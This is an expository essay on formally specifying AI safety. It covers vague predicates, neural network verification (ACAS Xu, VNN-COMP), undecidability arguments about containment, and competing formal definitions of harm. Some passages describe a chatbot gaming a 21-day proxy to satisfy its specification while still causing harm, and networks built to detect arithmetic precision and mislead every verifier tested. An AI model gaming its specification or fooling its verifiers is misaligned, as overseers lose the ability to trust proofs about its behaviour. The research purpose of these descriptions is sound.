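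The drafter could do the same with "harmful" and count advice about a cough as harmful if it recommends waiting more than 21 days. Her reason for choosing 21 would be that most coughs from colds have cleared up by then, which is a medical reason and doesn't depend on what "harmful" means. Someone drafting a rule for compensation might reasonably choose a longer wait. Both cutoffs divide the borderline cases without reclassifying the clear ones. The Stanford entry calls this conservativeness, but notes that a precisification sometimes does better overall by reclassifying a few clear cases.

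The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. This is a good objection if the aim is to understand harm, but it has less force if the aim is to keep a chatbot from telling people to ignore a serious cough, because we can then judge the exact predicate by how well it serves that aim.

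An explication that is similar enough to a vague concept for a zoologist may not be similar enough for a specification that a capable system is trying to satisfy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute. A chatbot trained to stay within the 21-day limit could tell the smoker to wait three weeks, then repeat that advice when she comes back. Each piece of advice would meet the definition, but she would still see a doctor far too late.

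Carnap's proposal leaves the weakened premise 3 in place but challenges premise 4, because it allows an exact predicate to be good enough without matching the old concept case by case. Premise 4 therefore remains open, as do premise 1 (a proof of safety needs exact predicates) and premise 2 (the predicates that matter for safety are vague).

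## What can be proved about a neural network once the predicate is exact

With an exact predicate, a drafter can prove a good deal about a neural network, as long as the network is small. The best-known demonstration uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

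The developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace the table. Certifiers had previously relied on tests such as 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out to cover every input with proofs.

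### One property of ACAS Xu

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Its five inputs are the distance $\rho$ to the intruder in feet, the angle $\theta$ to the intruder and the intruder's relative heading $\psi$ in radians, and the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. It returns a score for each possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

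One property that Katz and colleagues checked is about an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the drone. They defined this situation with inequalities:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a heading of 3.14 would be exactly opposite to the drone's own. For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score:

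$$y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}})$$

The predicate has a sharp boundary and can be written without defining "dangerous." Two people with the same network file can check any given input and get the same answer, apart from rounding errors.

A solver tries to prove the property by looking for a counterexample. It adds the negation of the output condition, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be less than or equal to each of the other four scores. It then searches for an input that satisfies all the inequalities. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for the whole region.

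### A worked example with two neurons

The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units, or neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when its output is zero.

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

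$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2 - 3x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose someone wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network. Since $x$ is between 0 and 1, $2x-1$ is between $-1$ and 1, so $h_1$ is between 0 and 1. Likewise, $2-3x$ is between $-1$ and 2, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 2. This proves only that $y$ is at most 3. The method doesn't take into account that $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both reach their maximum for the same input, since $h_1$ is largest at $x=1$ and $h_2$ at $x=0$.

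Splitting into cases on $h_1$ solves this. If $h_1$ is off, $y$ equals $h_2$, which is at most 2. If $h_1$ is on, $x$ is at least 0.5, so $h_2$ is at most 0.5 and $y$ is at most 1.5. The output is below 2.5 in both cases, so there is no need to split on $h_2$.

A tool can also avoid splitting by using lines instead of single numbers as bounds. A ReLU's graph bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the part between them. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so $h_1 \le x$, and $h_2$ goes from 2 to 0, so $h_2 \le 2-2x$. Adding these gives $y \le 2-x$, which is at most 2, and in this case 2 is the true maximum.

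Now suppose the claim is that $y$ never falls below 0.4. A tester who tries 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gets outputs of 2, 1.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, all of which are fine. A solver goes through the four combinations of on and off:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Range of $x$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 1/2 | $2-3x$ |
| on | on | 1/2 to 2/3 | $1-x$ |
| on | off | 2/3 to 1 | $2x-1$ |
| off | off | none | – |

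Within each row the network is a straight line, so the solver only has to handle linear inequalities. In the second row, $1-x$ is below 0.4 whenever $x$ is above 0.6. The solver can report $x = 0.65$ as a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network on 0.65 and getting 0.35.

### From two units to 300

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, too many for any computer to check. Katz and colleagues avoided checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Their solver starts with values that may violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on the values, which often proves that a unit can only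 be on or can only be off. They often found that after the solver had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

The solver proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total. The test left out three networks for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had at least a minute before losing vertical separation. A different property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took about 110 hours, and the solver ran out of time on four of the 45 networks.

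Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The proof turns a famous hard puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to make each of many variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is something like "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate a clause with parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

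$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the total can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. So a method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle. This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify.

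Exactness did not guarantee that the researchers had picked the right property. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and much slower. The researchers found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but later decided that these were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the specification rather than the networks. Another counterexample was a real fault in a network, which disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

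The proof of the head-on property shows that the network won't classify this situation as clear, but it doesn't show that the drone will avoid a collision. At the speeds in the property's definition, the aircraft approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about seven metres sideways in that time. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the proof and suggest combining their method with separate work on the regions in which collisions can't occur.

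### How far verification reaches now

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, in which 13 tools took part. Each instance is one property of one network, to be proved or refuted within a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

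Three tools solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu instances, within a total time limit of six hours. Other results for the winner were more mixed:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generating images of a car at a set distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
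| Classifying small images (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The image generators include some of the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs vary.

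The overall figure of 94 per cent somewhat overstates what the tools can do. Almost a third of the instances came from a single benchmark, a sentence classifier with only 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances in a set that its proposers had deliberately filled with difficult cases.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as the competition's largest network. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their leading closed models.

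The gap is much wider for transformers, the type of network behind language models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of two image-classifying transformers. Its proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. One has two layers and the other has three. Each has about 70,000 parameters and classifies only about 60 per cent of images correctly. The benchmark appeared again in 2026.

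Verifiers can also give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. False claims of proof are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which can easily be checked by running the network on them. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which an auditable certificate would need.

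### The argument from undecidability

Some people think that better tools can't solve the problem even in principle. They start from Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to essentially any property of what programs compute, and Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied these results to AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

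No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever runs some unsafe function. If one could, then for any program P that never calls the function, someone could write a new program that runs P and then calls it. The new program would be unsafe exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether P stops, and no procedure can do that for every such P. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligent machine should be general enough to run any program, so nobody could guarantee that it is safe.

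*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, there are proofs of Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can write programs to be easier to verify, and they could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

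The reply is clearly right for the networks in this section. A ReLU network finishes after a fixed number of operations, and Katz and colleagues proved that, given enough time, their method can decide whether such a network has any given linear property. These properties are therefore decidable, although the time needed to check them is a serious obstacle.

The reply is weaker for AI agents that write and run programs, as coding assistants now routinely do, because these systems are closer to the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues had in mind. A designer can still restrict them, for example by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps, or by running only programs that a checker has proved safe. The checker would have to reject some harmless programs, since it couldn't recognise all of them, and users would lose some of the generality they wanted. CSER also concedes that a system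 can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Single precision, a common number format, keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. As a result, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. Different chips and software libraries add a network's numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

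The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to a boundary, and someone can also design a network to exploit them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above could trigger the change. Their attacks misled every verifier they tested. They argue that even a verifier that handles its own rounding errors correctly may only have bounded the output the network would have with exact arithmetic, which can differ from its output on the deployed machine.

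Exact arithmetic was too slow for Katz and colleagues' solver, so they used rounded arithmetic, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when the error grew too large. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

VNN-COMP's organisers have changed how they treat borderline counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the region, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one software package. If that output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still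 gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this can't make the verdict independent of the software in cases so close to the boundary.

They have in effect defined the predicate by the reading of a particular device, as if a speed limit were defined by what a certified radar gun shows. That is fine for a competition. For a deployed system, the equivalent would be proving the property for the exact software and hardware in use, which Szász and colleagues argue is computationally much harder. The proof would also cover only that software and hardware.

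### Local robustness and what looks the same

Many of the competition's properties are about images, where there is no counterpart to "distance at most 1,800 feet". People want a classifier to give the same answer to two pictures that look the same. Since nobody can write "looks the same" as an inequality, researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image $x$ if every image $x'$ within a distance $\delta$ gets the same label:

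$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

The distance on the left is the largest change in any single pixel value. The predicate is exact, and solvers can handle it the same way as the ACAS Xu property, but someone has to choose $\delta$. When Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks, they found that the largest $\delta$ at which it held varied between inputs, and concluded that people would need to set an acceptable value for each input.

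Pixel distance is a poor match for what people see, whatever limit is set on it. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. If a thin white line on a black background moves one pixel to the left, the picture looks the same, but the pixels along the line change by 1, the largest change possible. If every pixel may change by 0.5, any picture can become a plain grey rectangle, so a network that was robust at that distance around every image would have to give them all the same label.

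Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this second problem affects real certified networks. They altered images of handwritten digits, staying within the certified distance but changing the images enough that people saw a different digit. The network kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, and that answer was now wrong. If the true digit changes within the certified distance, the certificate guarantees a mistake, because the network gives the same label to two images that should have different ones. The researchers also found that training a network to resist small changes could make it worse at noticing the changes that matter.

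Using a smaller distance can reduce the problem. The transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP allows each colour value to change by 1/255, which is a single step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Such a small change seems unlikely to turn a cat into a dog. But a proof at that distance covers very few of the changes that occur in real camera images, such as a shadow or a slightly different angle.

Other researchers have tried to improve the distance measure. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the distance between two images by comparing the activity they cause inside a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Ghazanfari and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, showed that attackers can fool such learned measures too, and trained one with provable limits on how much a small change can affect it. A learned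 measure probably comes closer to "looks the same", but the specification then depends on a network that nobody has proved accurate.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, suggest comparing scenes instead of pixels. A scene describes what is in front of the camera, such as the positions of cars and cyclists, and a program called a renderer turns it into an image. The network should then give similar answers for images of any two similar scenes. This would handle the line that moves by one pixel, because the scene has barely changed. Someone must still decide which features belong in a scene and when two scenes count as similar, and Seshia and colleagues say much of this work remains to be done.

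### How do you specify "a car"?

None of these versions of robustness requires the network's answer to be right. A network that labels a lorry as a bird house, and does the same for every similar image, is robust. To prove that it recognises cars, a verifier would need a pixel definition of "car", and nobody has one, just as nobody has one for "pedestrian". Seshia (2021) raises this problem by asking "How do you specify 'a car'?" in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*.

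His answer is that engineers may not need to. They can specify what the whole vehicle has to do, even if they can't specify what its perception network has to do. For an automatic brake, he and his colleagues write:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\,\text{vehicle moving} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{vehicle}},\, x_{\text{object}}) > \Delta\,\big]$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. The formula doesn't mention pixels, labels or anything else about the network. Because the formula also requires that the vehicle be moving before the distance counts, a car parked one metre from a garage wall doesn't violate it, although a car that never moves would satisfy it too.

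This also helps separate the errors that matter from the ones that don't. In work with Tommaso Dreossi and Alexandre Donzé, Seshia replaced the network with a simpler function and used the specification for the whole system to guide a search for images that the real network got wrong. Among the misclassified images he shows from this work, one was of no concern for the car's safety and another was a real hazard, although local robustness treats both errors alike.

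The method finds failures, but it doesn't prove that there are none. Seshia and colleagues explain that the constraints they can derive for the network guide the search for counterexamples but are not a specification of the network. To prove that the car keeps its distance, they would still have to show that the network detects objects well enough in every situation the world model covers.

The formula refers to the position of an object, so somebody still has to decide what counts as an obstacle. This is easy in a simulator, because a programmer put each object there and can decide whether pigeons and plastic bags are on the list. The difficult predicate is now part of the world model instead of the network, and whether that model is accurate enough is a separate problem. This still seems like progress, because people can agree on a list of objects much more easily than on a definition of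 a car in pixels, and instruments can measure distance.

The approach works because the purpose of a brake is physical. Seshia and colleagues claim only that an overall specification can be precise "at least for engineered systems", and a chatbot that gives medical advice has no obvious equivalent of distance. If we specify the effects of the whole system instead of the network's answers, the requirement becomes that nobody who follows the advice comes to harm, and the drafter didn't know how to define the predicate "harm".

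## Attempts to define harm exactly

Computer scientists have published several formal definitions of "harm" that a drafter can choose from. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act uses "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Philosophers have had little success in defining the concept. Ben Bradley, one of those who tried, called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" in 2012 and recommended replacing it with better-behaved concepts.

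### Harm as a constraint on plans

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

To prevent this, they added a constraint called *dont-disturb* to the agent's planner, the program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Let $W_0$ describe the world before the plan starts and $W_j$ the world after its $j$-th action. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*$(C)$ if, for every step $j$ and every way $\theta$ of filling in the variables in $C$ with particular things:

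$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the description on the left guarantees the condition on the right. So if $C$ was true of something at the start, no action may make it false. For the files, $C$ is "this file is on tape or still exists", which becomes false when the agent deletes a file without a backup.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every *dont-disturb* constraint. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner can add a step that copies the file to tape first. If an action does damage only under certain conditions, the planner can make sure those conditions don't hold. Otherwise it has to reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, the agent disobeys the order. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, *restore*, which requires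 the agent to tidy up by the end of the plan, for example by compressing files again after reading them. The user's orders take priority over *restore* but not over *dont-disturb*.

These constraints are exact only because of the strong assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that the effects of its actions are certain, and that nothing else changes the world. The constraints also contain no general account of harm. The planner protects files because someone thought to write a condition about them. Weld and Etzioni presented the paper mainly as a call to arms and didn't claim to have found the right way to formalise Asimov's law.

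A definition of harm can use the initial state as a baseline if only the agent changes the world. This doesn't hold in medicine, where a patient may get worse whatever the doctor does. To decide whether the doctor harmed her, we need to know what would have happened if the doctor had acted differently.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. If $x$ is the context, $y$ is the actual outcome and $U$ measures how good things are for the person, the harm is:

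$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. For each possible value $y^*$ of that outcome, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if she wouldn't have been. It weights each amount by the probability of $y^*$ given what actually happened, then adds the results. (For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.) An action's expected harm, calculated in advance, is the average harm over its possible outcomes.

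Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rate is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ for Treatment 1 and also 0.8 for Treatment 2. But the two treatments differ in who dies. If a patient's response to each treatment is independent of whether she would have survived the disease, 100 patients divide up as follows:

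| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have lived | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died | Lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died | Dies | 20 | 10 |

If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived without treatment. This is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, a preference that can be explained by their formula but not by survival rates.

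They also proved that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome can reliably prevent needless harm. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes come about would lead an agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its developers retrained it after the change. So a drafter can't express harm in this sense with a predicate like "the patient dies", and has to refer to what would have happened under a different action.

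This makes harm hard to measure. The figure of 0.1 depends on assuming independence. If the patients whom Treatment 2 kills were all going to die of the disease anyway, the harm would be 0, and if they were all going to live, it would be 0.2. The survival rates would be the same in each case. An ordinary trial can't tell these cases apart, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave her untreated. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation needs a causal model as well as data on outcomes.

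### A causal definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues ask only whether there was harm, not how much. Their causal model $M$ consists of variables and the equations that determine their values, and a context $c$ sets the background conditions. The variable $O$ is the outcome for the person. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1, and a default utility $d$ sets the level below which an outcome can count as harm.

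The definition starts with causation. Doing $x$ rather than $x'$ causes outcome $o$ rather than $o'$ if:

- AC1: the action and the outcome both occur, so $(M,c) \models X = x \wedge O = o$.
- AC2: there are variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that $(M,c) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\; O = o'$, where $o' \ne o$.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no part of it would be enough on its own.

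The square brackets in AC2 mean "if someone set these variables to these values". When $W$ is empty, AC2 requires that a different action would have led to a different outcome, which lawyers call the "but for" test. A non-empty $W$ lets us keep some facts as they actually were while we imagine the different action.

Doing $x$ then harms the person if there are an alternative $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that:

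- H1: $u(o) < d$. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: doing $x$ rather than $x'$ causes $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$. The action causes a worse outcome instead of a better one.

It *strictly* harms the person if, in addition:

- H3: $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what would really have happened under $x'$, with nothing kept fixed. The alternative would not have turned out even worse.

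### Thieves, golf clubs and a crash barrier

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the formula for counterfactual harm gives zero, although Alice clearly seems to have harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption. The causal definition handles it by holding fixed the fact that Eve steals nothing. If Alice hadn't stolen the clubs either, Bob would still have them, so Alice harmed him.

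Richens and colleagues get the same verdict from a second version of their formula, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. They leave out the path from Alice's theft through Eve's decision. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom to tailor the result, but the verdicts of Beckers and colleagues also depend on modelling choices. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. A model with variables only for the heart attack, the cannonball and the death yields a verdict of no harm. Beckers and colleagues get the intuitive answer by adding variables that record which of the two killed him.

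The definitions also have to distinguish harming from failing to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of having no clubs, so Robin's utility isn't below the default and H1 fails. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action, so what Batman did doesn't differ from the default. The verdict changes if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues think a customer who doesn't tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. They point out that the golf and tipping cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, so the different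 verdicts come from the default alone.

Sometimes no default utility works well. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but would be too afraid to if he were holding a golf club, and Alice, who has clubs but owes Bob nothing, doesn't give him one. Richens and colleagues use this case as a counterexample to the causal definition. The default utility has to be higher than the utility of being robbed, or the definition wouldn't count Eve's robbery as harm. But then it also counts Alice as harming Bob, because he would have been safe if she had given him a club.

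They also imagine a drowning soldier whose officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing, and the soldier dies. Under the causal definition, we may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. The harm even counts as strict, because H3 excludes only cases where the alternative would have turned out worse, and a real rescue attempt would also have ended in the soldier's death. This verdict is very strange, even though the same method gave the right one for the two thieves.

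When an injury prevents a worse one, the disagreement can be about which actions were possible. Suppose a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, injuring him. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0 to hitting the stationary car, 0.5 to Bob's injury and 1 to no injury. With a default utility of 1, the system harmed Bob. If its only alternative was to do nothing, H3 fails, so the harm was not strict and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the system could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If we add this option to the model, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict. The counterfactual formula gives a harm of 0 if the default is doing nothing and 0.5 if the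 default is alerting Bob.

Richens and colleagues doubt that one causal formula can cover all such cases. In one story, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same causal equations, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore leave out the effect of Alice's action on the other thief when they assess the theft, but include its effect on Eve when they assess the shooting. The causal definition would classify both as harm that isn't strict. If the intuition is right, the equations leave out something that matters, and someone has to examine each case to choose which version of the formula to use.

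### Amounts of harm

A yes-or-no definition can't help someone choose the less harmful of two options. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the amount of harm relative to an alternative outcome $o'$ as:

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

The harm relative to an alternative is how far the actual outcome falls short of the default or of that alternative, whichever is lower. The total harm is the largest such amount among the alternatives that pass the causal test.

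The choice of default, the utility below which an outcome counts as harm, can reverse a recommendation. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her, with a utility of 1, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing her, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the medication does 0.5 of harm and the surgery an expected 0.01, so a doctor who wants to minimise harm should operate. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has been on the medication for years, the same medical facts imply that the medication does no harm and the surgery an expected 0.005, so the doctor should leave her on the medication.

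Beckers and colleagues also recalculate the harm of the two treatments. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, not only with no treatment. On this account, Treatment 2 harms all of the 20 per cent of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on Treatment 2, who make up $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16 per cent, of the total. Richens and colleagues had calculated 10 per cent for Treatment 2 and 0 for Treatment 1.

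Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would normally call Treatment 1 less effective for those 16 per cent, not harmful to them. This seems right as a description of how people talk about medicines. Beckers and colleagues counter that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so minimising harm would favour no treatment over Treatment 2. That is true, but Richens and colleagues recommend maximising expected utility minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the harm, not minimising harm alone. Treatment 2 then scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

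A similar disagreement has since arisen in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients. According to Beckers and colleagues, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give extra weight to the chance of killing someone who would have recovered without treatment. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a simpler version of their own dispute with Richens and colleagues, because Mueller and Pearl also use no treatment as the default.

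Harm to many people raises another problem. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compares one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people. He argues that most people think the death is worse than the headaches, however many headaches there are. They also think the risk, which would kill five people on average, is worse than the death. Yet they seem to think the headaches are worse than the risk, since people with headaches accept about that much risk by driving to the pharmacy. These judgements form a circle, so no single scale of harm can fit them all. Adding up harms, as Richens and colleagues do, also contradicts the first judgement, because enough headaches will outweigh any finite harm from a death.

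Beckers and colleagues try to break the circle by weighting the probabilities. People treat the familiar risk of driving as practically zero but exaggerate an unfamiliar risk, such as the poisonous gas in Norcross's example, so the two risks get different weights. For the single death, Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty whenever a policy harms some small or identifiable group much more than everyone else. Both suggestions fit the intuitions better than simple addition, but with any fixed penalty, a large enough number of headaches still outweighs the death. A safety specification also probably shouldn't copy people's tendency to ignore familiar risks. As Beckers and colleagues note, many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, and more people died as a result.

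### What the formulas leave to judgement

Each of these definitions of harm gives a definite answer once someone has supplied a causal model, a utility function and a default. Whether people can agree on those inputs is a separate question.

Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether their definition of harm applies is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that make neural networks difficult to verify, so it may take a long time. They expect the models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues respond that this limit would exclude most of machine learning, including their own simple model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, where the dose can be any number in a range. Using their formula, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduced the treatment's effect by only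 2 per cent.

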